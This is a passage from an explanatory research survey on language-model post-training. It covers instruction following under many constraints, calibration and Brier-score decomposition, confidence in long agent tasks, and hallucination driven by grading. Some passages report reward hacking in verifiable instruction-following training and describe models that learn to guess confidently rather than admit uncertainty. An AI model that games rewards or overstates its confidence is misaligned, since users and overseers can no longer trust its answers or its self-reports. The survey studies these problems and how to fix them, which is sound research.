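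These results would be less striking if the base models had already been trained on instruction data during pre-training, as is now common. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on answers alone again gave about 43%.

The concern is serious for newer base models. A model with instruction data in its pre-training has already had some of its instruction training, so the small amount it needs afterwards is not the total. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of a small model that differed only in the last phase of pre-training, where one received 7% instruction data. That version scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that removing instruction and reasoning data from pre-training cut accuracy on GSM8K,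 a set of school maths problems, from 47% to 3%. The removed data included mathematics, so lost practice in maths could account for much of that drop.

### What tuning changes inside a model

Experiments on models' internals partly support the idea that tuning reuses what is already in the model. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied OLMo-2 models before and after each stage of post-training. They gave a model an instruction, such as to state the antonym of an adjective, followed by the adjective. They then copied the model's internal state at the end of the instruction into a second run with the adjective but no instruction. If the antonym rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, the copied state must have carried the instruction.

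Both tuned and base models formed internal states that represented the request. Tuning added the ability to use those states to select the right processing route in later layers. This fits the results from Hewitt and colleagues, since a base model could represent a request without acting on it.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contradict what a model has learned. In three small models, tuning preserved the components that determine whether the model follows the prompt or its own knowledge. However, the tuned models rejected short false statements in the prompt more often than the base models did. This scepticism disappeared when the same claim appeared in a coherent passage.

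Post-training can also change more than the format of answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces one effect of post-training to weights in the early layers. The effect altered how the model drew on earlier text as it processed the question, and affected the quality of its judgments. If post-training had only adjusted the form of answers, we would expect changes only in the last stages of processing.

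### Keeping several constraints in force

Most of the evidence that little training is enough comes from requests with a single aim. Real requests often have several constraints, and a model that is fairly reliable on each one can still be unreliable at meeting them all. If it meets each of k constraints with probability p and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability p^k. At p = 0.9, that is 73% for three constraints and 43% for eight. Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed that InstructGPT got worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints.

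The usual test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, and leading models now score close to 100%. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, built from conversations in which the user adds constraints along the way. The test includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every checkable constraint in 48.4% of tasks.

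On average, models succeeded at 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of tasks with two, and 12.5% of tasks with three. They met roughly the same share of individual constraints in each case, so the success rate fell because each added constraint was another chance to fail. In conversations of four to ten turns, models met the earliest constraints as often as the latest, so forgetting did not cause the decline there.

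The checkable constraints are demanding and rather artificial, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. On open-ended instructions about tone, persona or scope, models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. But each task contained an average of 6.8 requirements, and the best model met all of them in only 76.5% of tasks.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints, and found that a heavier load also makes each constraint harder to meet. The average success rate on a single constraint closely followed

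72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each added constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met 41% of them individually but all eight in only 5.7% of cases. (One model with independent failures at 41% would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the stronger models probably account for most of the 5.7%.) GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

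Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words when the prompt asked for 50. By Harding and Sharadin's test, these models were trying but lacked the skill. Vasileva also found that planning before writing made no difference, and that revising the answer or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more constraints before performance collapsed. Both findings suggest that the failures came more from limited capability than from a disposition not to comply.

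The number of constraints matters less when each applies to a different part of the text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents and scored the weighted share of constraints they met. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section and 0.71 when all applied to the whole document, although the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, scored 0.88 and 0.65. When the researchers added constraints to other sections, GPT-5 nano, a small model, did noticeably worse on the section they were scoring, while larger models barely changed. We would expect this if models differ in how much they can keep track of.

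### When training for reasoning weakens obedience

In 2025 several teams found that better reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds one to three constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, to each of 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints on only 50.71% of the problems.

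To test whether reasoning training was responsible, the researchers trained four models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate long worked solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. Its average maths score rose from 13.59% to 32.82%, while the share of MathIF problems on which it met all constraints fell from 15.95% to 7.62%. That share also fell in the other three models, but by only one or two percentage points, or five to nine of the 420 problems.

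Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer, so they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints on 59.29% of problems instead of 43.81%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The first result means that the model could already meet more constraints than it did without the reminder.

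Studies of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it chooses the next one, may explain this trade-off. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that models gave the constraints more attention when they failed maths tasks than when they succeeded. A model may break a constraint if it gives it too little attention and get the maths wrong if it gives it too much.

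More recent results are more favourable to reasoning. Xu and colleagues compared finished models with reasoning switched off and on. Switching it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate on their checkable tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, a larger gain than from making the model almost seven times bigger. Fu and colleagues had trained models with rewards for correct maths but none for obeying constraints, so the loss they found may come from those rewards rather than from reasoning itself. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns that averages can still hide losses on particular types of constraint.

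Reasoning models also follow instructions about their reasoning less often than instructions about their answers. In *ReasonIF* (2025), the rates were 15.6% and 57.3%. Most benchmarks would miss this gap, and they also miss whether models follow instructions about procedure. A program can count the words in an answer, but as *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out, the answer's text doesn't show whether a model read each file individually as the user asked.

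Some developers now train for both goals at once. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding behavioural requirements to the coding tasks used to train agents, and separately tracking how often the agents completed a task and how often they followed the requirements.

### Does tuning only change the form of answers?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test while "knowledge" and "format" remain vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

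C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit on it.

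For some of their tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, while a post-trained model needed far less to reach the same level. So whether tuning looks superficial depends on the level of performance one is aiming for.

For ordinary requests with one aim, the hypothesis holds up well, since three rules that say nothing about recipes cannot have taught a model to write one. It holds up less well on demanding tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 maths examples improved a base model's maths far more than 1,000 general examples in the LIMA style. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that small, carefully selected training sets helped on tests of knowledge, but that the full data gave better results on IFEval.

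Multi-constraint tasks provide the clearest evidence against it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had only learned the 25 constraint types in IFEval. They wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types, and leading models of the time scored below 50%. They then ran reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of prompts, none of which used the IFBench constraints, and programs checked the constraints and assigned the reward. The table gives percentage scores for Tülu, which had already been post-trained, and for a Qwen2.5 base model, which had not.

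| Test | Tülu before | Tülu after | Qwen2.5 base model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| AlpacaEval (general quality of answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 | 15.3 |

Tülu's gain on new constraints is hard to explain as a change of format, since its training did not include the formats in the test. It got better at tasks like counting, copying and placing words. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model could already meet such constraints occasionally. *VerIF* (2025) did find that two models' scores on IFEval were over 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one, though researchers dispute what success over many attempts shows about ability. But if a capability is measured by how success falls as tasks get harder, a model that reliably meets constraints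 it used to miss has gained capability.

A model can be much better at one component than another. The Qwen model followed more of the new constraints than Tülu did, but its answers were almost worthless by general standards, partly because it had no other post-training. Tülu's answers also got worse by those standards. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models with this training tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe.

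### Whether explanations have produced better methods

Research into how instruction following forms has already produced methods that raise scores, though most of the gains are narrow. Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint, based on the idea that distance weakens it, which raised obedience but reduced correct answers. Pyatkin and colleagues diagnosed overfitting and responded by writing 29 new types of training constraint. They also found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt works better than training with fewer, even for tests that use at most three.

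Later research examined the side effects of that method. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) concludes that the reward ignores how plausible a response would be as an answer to the request without its constraints, and it offers a corrected method, CALIF, that takes this into account. Goldstein and colleagues made the required content part of the reward. Their training greatly improved scores on their own benchmark without lowering scores on AdvancedIF, a harder outside test. Training on the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues lowered AdvancedIF scores.

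Research on where instruction following is located inside models has been less productive in this respect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe how models represent instructions but do not offer a way to make models follow them better. They note that other teams had already improved instruction following by steering (pushing a model's internal state in a chosen direction) without learning much about how it works. Hewitt and colleagues' three rules raised a base model's win rate tenfold, but a developer would have no use for them because ordinary tuning works much better.

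## Is calibration a skill or a habit?

Skill and habit are easier to separate in calibration than in instruction following, because a standard score for stated probabilities splits algebraically into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from actual accuracy, and anyone with a record of a model's past answers can remove much of it by relabelling those probabilities. Refinement measures how well the model separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, which relabelling can't improve. Calibration in the strict sense therefore looks mostly like a habit, and the skill is mainly in refinement. The distinction is less clear when a model answers unfamiliar questions.

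### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared error of stated probabilities. Let q be the confidence a model states in an answer, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer scores (q − a)², so lower is better. Now take all the answers with the same stated confidence q, and let r be the share of them that are right. Their average score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = q² − 2qr + r = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

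The calibration error is (q − r)², which is zero when confidence (q) matches accuracy (r). Refinement is r(1 − r), which doesn't depend on q. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers in the group are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The Brier score for the whole test is the sum of these two quantities, averaged over all the groups and weighted by group size.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 99% confidence on half of its answers and gets 90% of those right. It states 70% confidence on the other half and gets 50% of those right. B's calibration error is the average of (0.99 − 0.90)² and (0.70 − 0.50)², or about 0.024. Its refinement is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17.

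| Model | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.024 | 0.17 | 0.194 | 0.74 |
| B, relabelled | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

B is overconfident throughout, yet it scores better than the perfectly calibrated A. Replacing B's 99% with 90% and its 70% with 50% improves its score further, to 0.17, although B has no new information. Relabelling can't help A, which gives every answer the same number. This relabelling leaves B's AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the numbers rank right answers against wrong ones.

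Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE), the average unsquared gap between confidence and accuracy. By ECE alone, A looks far better than B (0 versus 0.145), but A's confidence would be useless to a traveller deciding which train connections to check.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1968 and describes a finer split of the score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. A and B both have an uncertainty of 0.21 because each is right 70% of the time. Subtracting B's discrimination of 0.04 from its uncertainty gives a refinement of 0.17.

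Relabelling works only while the mix of questions stays similar. Suppose half of A's questions concern trains, where it is right 90% of the time, and half concern plumbing, where it is right 50% of the time. Its stated confidence of 70% matches its overall accuracy, but is 20 points too low on trains and 20 points too high on plumbing. If the questions shift towards plumbing, A becomes overconfident. To stay calibrated, it would have to recognise the subject of each question, which is part of refinement.

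### Why predicting text produces calibration

Pre-training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that whenever a model gives one of two possible continuations a probability of 70%, that continuation is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty in these cases is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the penalty to 0.673. The model can make this general correction without learning any new fact about the subject, so training is likely to produce it.

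*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, found the calibration that this argument predicts. It tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the options were labeled with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to each letter closely matched how often it was right. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

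The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of right answers as the target. After training on trivia alone, the largest model was good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to get them right, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was poor, at 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. Since the ranking was already good, most of the gain probably came from correcting the probabilities the model gave. On a story-completion task, the same extra training raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.85, so the model also got better at distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

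A model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of a single word is a poor guide to the model's confidence in a longer answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

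Their explanation extends the argument about penalties. To become less confident in Paris, a model has to adjust the probability of its first word before it has written the answer, which it can do only if it can predict its likely answer. Base models should therefore be calibrated on questions they answer immediately, but may lose calibration when they reason first and can't yet predict the answer they will reach. The researchers fully proved one of the three steps in this argument and weaker versions of the other two.

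Their experiments supported it. In more than 650 tests on trivia and maths, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were better calibrated.

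### How later training disturbs calibration

Rewarding correct answers affects a model differently from penalizing its predictions. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer X a 60% chance of being right and answer Y a 40% chance. Under text prediction, the best policy is to produce X 60% of the time. Under a reward of 1 for each right answer, that policy earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always answering X earns 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards always answering X. If we read its confidence from its probabilities, it will then seem nearly certain of X, although it has learned nothing new about either answer.

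*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning on maths, the model's average confidence on problems from a school competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even as its reasoning improved.

Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models appeared badly calibrated, but that changing one setting, the temperature, largely fixed the problem. Temperature flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities without changing their order. At the researchers' setting of 2.5, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes roughly 86% to 14%. The same setting worked on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left the underlying information intact.

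OpenAI saw the same decline in GPT-4 in 2023. The base model's probabilities on part of MMLU closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. Yet on average the two versions did equally well on the multiple-choice sections of the exams OpenAI tried. Here calibration got worse without any visible loss of ability, as one would expect if post-training had changed a habit.

The type of training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences was significantly worse. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same penalty as text prediction, while preference training uses a different one.

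If post-training mostly changes a model's confidence scores, the information behind them should survive inside the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of base and post-trained models. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, simple facts were stored in almost the same places before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The paper also found a direction in the base model's internal states that separated true statements from false ones. A detector built from that direction worked about as well on the post-trained model as one built from the post-trained model's own states.

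However, they could not find what had changed the confidence. They examined entropy neurons, components that spread out or concentrate a model's probabilities without changing which word is most likely. These were largely the same in base and post-trained models, so they don't explain the difference. The results are also limited to simple statements, such as which country a city is in. Recognising that such a statement is true differs from knowing how likely one's own answer to a hard question is to be right.

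The surviving information can be used to repair calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without changing any weights. The paper says the method introduces no new data or capabilities, but warns that users may trust better-calibrated answers too much.

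### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also build calibration into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer, and then state a confidence q. The reward was

R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. By contrast, a reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer.

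If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would leave the same loophole even with the correctness term. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

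The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems. They then tested both versions on questions similar to their training data and on unfamiliar ones, including trivia, common sense and graduate-level science. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error (ECE).

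| Trained on, tested on | Base model | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths, maths | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Maths, five other sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

Calibration improved a great deal everywhere. Accuracy barely changed on familiar questions, and on unfamiliar ones it rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. Calibration carried over imperfectly to unfamiliar questions, where the average gap was still large at 0.21, as we would expect from the example of the plumber.

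Most of the improvement in the Brier score could have come from a single correction to the model's overall confidence, with a small remainder from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.37, exactly what a model that was right 63% of the time would get by stating 100% confidence on every question. Giving every answer a confidence of 63% would have cut the score to 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. The new reward cut it to 0.21. The AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did learn to be more confident in answers that were more likely to be right.

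Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict which of those answers were right reached 0.07. A model could therefore learn from the available evidence which answers were doubtful, but the ordinary model did not use that evidence when prompted.

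### Whether calibration training costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues argue that the confidence term does not reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues dispute this. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward, it solved 32.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, compared with 40.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. The gap was smaller across five maths tests, where accuracy was 56.5% with the confidence term and 57.4% without it, but larger on one programming test, at 26.7% with the term and 32.0% without it.

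Their explanation is that the two goals conflict during training. When a model is already overconfident, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to make it more confident, while better calibration requires less confidence. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which covers only which behaviour earns the highest reward, not how training gets there.

Ma and colleagues therefore separated the goals. Their method, DCPO, rewards the text of the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for matching accuracy. The model trained with it scored 41.6% on AIME 2024 and averaged 60.8% across the five tests, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with 0.372 for ordinary training. Recombining the rewards cut average accuracy to 57.3%. But DCPO doesn't clearly make the model better at maths, because the ordinarily trained model averaged 60.4% when the researchers read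 its confidence from its probabilities instead of asking for it.

Later work also tries to limit the loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds statements of confidence within the reasoning and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports controlled comparisons between the Brier score and a linear score that simply favours putting more probability on the right answer. Accuracy did not differ in any comparison, but the linear score produced more extreme probabilities. Adjusting the temperature made them less extreme but left their order largely unchanged.

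One successor, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), reports a gain in accuracy in both maths and programming. Fan, Gao and colleagues noticed that models tend to write the same few percentages, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence score. Their method, CREDO, instead calculates confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved symbols, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. The accuracy gain came from giving more weight in training to confident mistakes and unexpected successes, where the gap between confidence and outcome is large. If the model is 90% confident, the gap is 0.9 when it is wrong and only 0.1 when it is right.

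CREDO is capability work by the definition used here, because it makes models solve more problems. But the extra accuracy comes from using confidence to direct training, so a developer who only corrected the model's stated confidence would not get it.

### When better confidence improves results

Models A and B, and the relabelled B, all get 70 of their 100 questions right. If a test allows one attempt at each question and counts only right answers, the quality of their confidence doesn't affect their scores. It matters when a person or a program acts on that confidence.

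Stated confidence can be used to choose among several attempts at a question. Damani and colleagues sampled multiple answers to each question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This gave higher average accuracy across seven sets of questions than a plain majority vote. If three attempts give X at 30% and two give Y at 80%, the plain vote picks X, while the weighted vote picks Y by 1.6 to 0.9. Model A would gain nothing from this method, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which makes the weighted vote equivalent to a plain one. Damani and colleagues also tried taking the single most confident answer. That choice depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so relabelling them in a way that preserves the order can't affect it.

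Deciding when to use a tool or ask the user depends on both calibration and refinement. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1, and a lookup, which always gives the right answer, counts as a loss of 0.4. A model should then look up any answer that it has less than a 60% chance of getting right. Model A never does so, and its 30 mistakes give it a loss of 30. Model B never states less than 70% confidence, so it also looks nothing up and has a loss of 30. Relabelling B's confidence levels adds no knowledge but reduces its loss to 25, because B then looks up the 50 answers it now marks at 50%, for a loss of 20, and makes five mistakes on the rest.

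If the penalty for a lookup is only 20% of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold rises to 80%. A looks up everything, for a total penalty of 20 units, while B looks up its weaker half, for a total of 15, with or without relabelling. Calibration error does harm here only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. At the higher lookup penalty, however, B's better refinement doesn't reduce its total until someone corrects the labels.

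A forecast is a probability, so better calibration is better forecasting performance. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. All of them had lower Brier scores and calibration errors than the base model. The model trained on the Brier score also had the best AUROC, so it seems to have been the best at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

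### Confidence during long tasks

Most of this research concerns single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier methods did not train an agent's confidence that it would eventually succeed at a long task. An agent that detected early that it was failing could stop, ask for help or try another approach before wasting hours.

Early signals of whether an agent will succeed at a task have so far been weak. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models research tasks that required searching the web or answering expert questions, with up to 80 tool calls each. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, not far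 above chance. All were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining the measures didn't help.

This is probably because agents often change direction. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right person's page. Its earlier estimates were based on searches it had since abandoned. After an agent's last change of direction, its confidence became steadily more informative.

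Early confidence was more useful in programming. On command-line tasks, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so an agent can't abandon an early mistake as easily as a bad search. The agents did change direction less often on these tasks.

The research agents also show that confidence can be poorly calibrated and still distinguish successes from failures. At the end of their runs, their average stated confidence was 65%, about twice their success rate, but ranking the runs by confidence was still a good way to identify failures. Li and colleagues used this to improve results by restarting a task whenever the final confidence was below 90% and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. This gave higher accuracy than interrupting agents midway to reconsider, with a similar number of steps.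 Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order, and moving the threshold to match, would trigger the same restarts, so the gain came from discrimination rather than calibration.

### What the explanations led to

Explaining how calibration forms has not by itself made models more capable. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts when base models will be calibrated but offers no way to improve their answers. Du and colleagues did not settle what caused the change in confidence. The temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues tried makes a model's probabilities better calibrated without changing its most likely answer.

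Explanations have had more effect when researchers used them to design training. The analysis by Ma and colleagues led to a method that avoids the accuracy loss of earlier calibration training, though its accuracy only roughly matches that of ordinary training. Fan and colleagues improved accuracy, but the gain came from a new way of weighting examples, not from their explanation of why stated percentages cluster. The explanation helped them get a more precise confidence signal, but they still had to build and test a way of learning from it.

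## Can a model become more honest about uncertainty without knowing more?

A model can have a well-founded level of confidence in an answer and still not report it. Suppose a tenant asks how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, and the model, based on what it has learned, gives "30 days" a 60% chance of being right. The model can answer "30 days", or it can add that it isn't sure and that the tenant should check. Both replies draw on the same knowledge, so a developer can get the model to give the second instead of the first without teaching it anything about deposits.

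A model can become more honest about uncertainty without knowing more, provided it can already tell its good answers from its doubtful ones. Whether the change looks like an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer, which may be part of the reason models answer confidently when they are unsure.

### Errors that come from predicting text

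Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models would produce some hallucinations even if their training text contained no mistakes.

Their proof connects writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Take birthdays. For each person there are 364 false dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Now build a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are random false ones. The model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as "judged valid" if its probability is above 1/364. Then

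share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (valid replies / false replies) − δ

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements make up only half of the judging test. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their actual share of real text. If δ is zero and the model misjudges 10% of the test, at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19%, of what it writes about birthdays will be false.

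Pre-training keeps δ small for the same reason it produces calibration, so a base model that never wrote a falsehood would predict text less well than it easily could. The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable for finished systems. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

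How often the judge fails depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents, but an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

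Other errors come from poor reasoning. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning fixes that kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training text. If the model can't look the date up, the only honest reply is that it doesn't know.

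### How grading teaches guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of grading answers rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper of the same name, gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while a model that says "I don't know" always scores zero.

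Kalai and colleagues looked at how "I don't know" is scored on ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

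Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks affects models more directly, because the reward is often the same right-or-wrong grade. The mathematics shows only which reply scores highest. The claim that developers' attention to accuracy keeps models hallucinating is a reasonable inference about how companies behave, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

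### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

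With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) The model that is 60% sure about the deposit has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would score 0.6 on average.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
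| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Exam boards have long used penalties like these, including on earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. Otherwise, whether a model that is 60% sure should answer depends on information it doesn't have, and a cautious model will score better under some penalties while a bold one will score better under others. Once the question states the confidence threshold that the penalty implies, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds that threshold and otherwise abstain.

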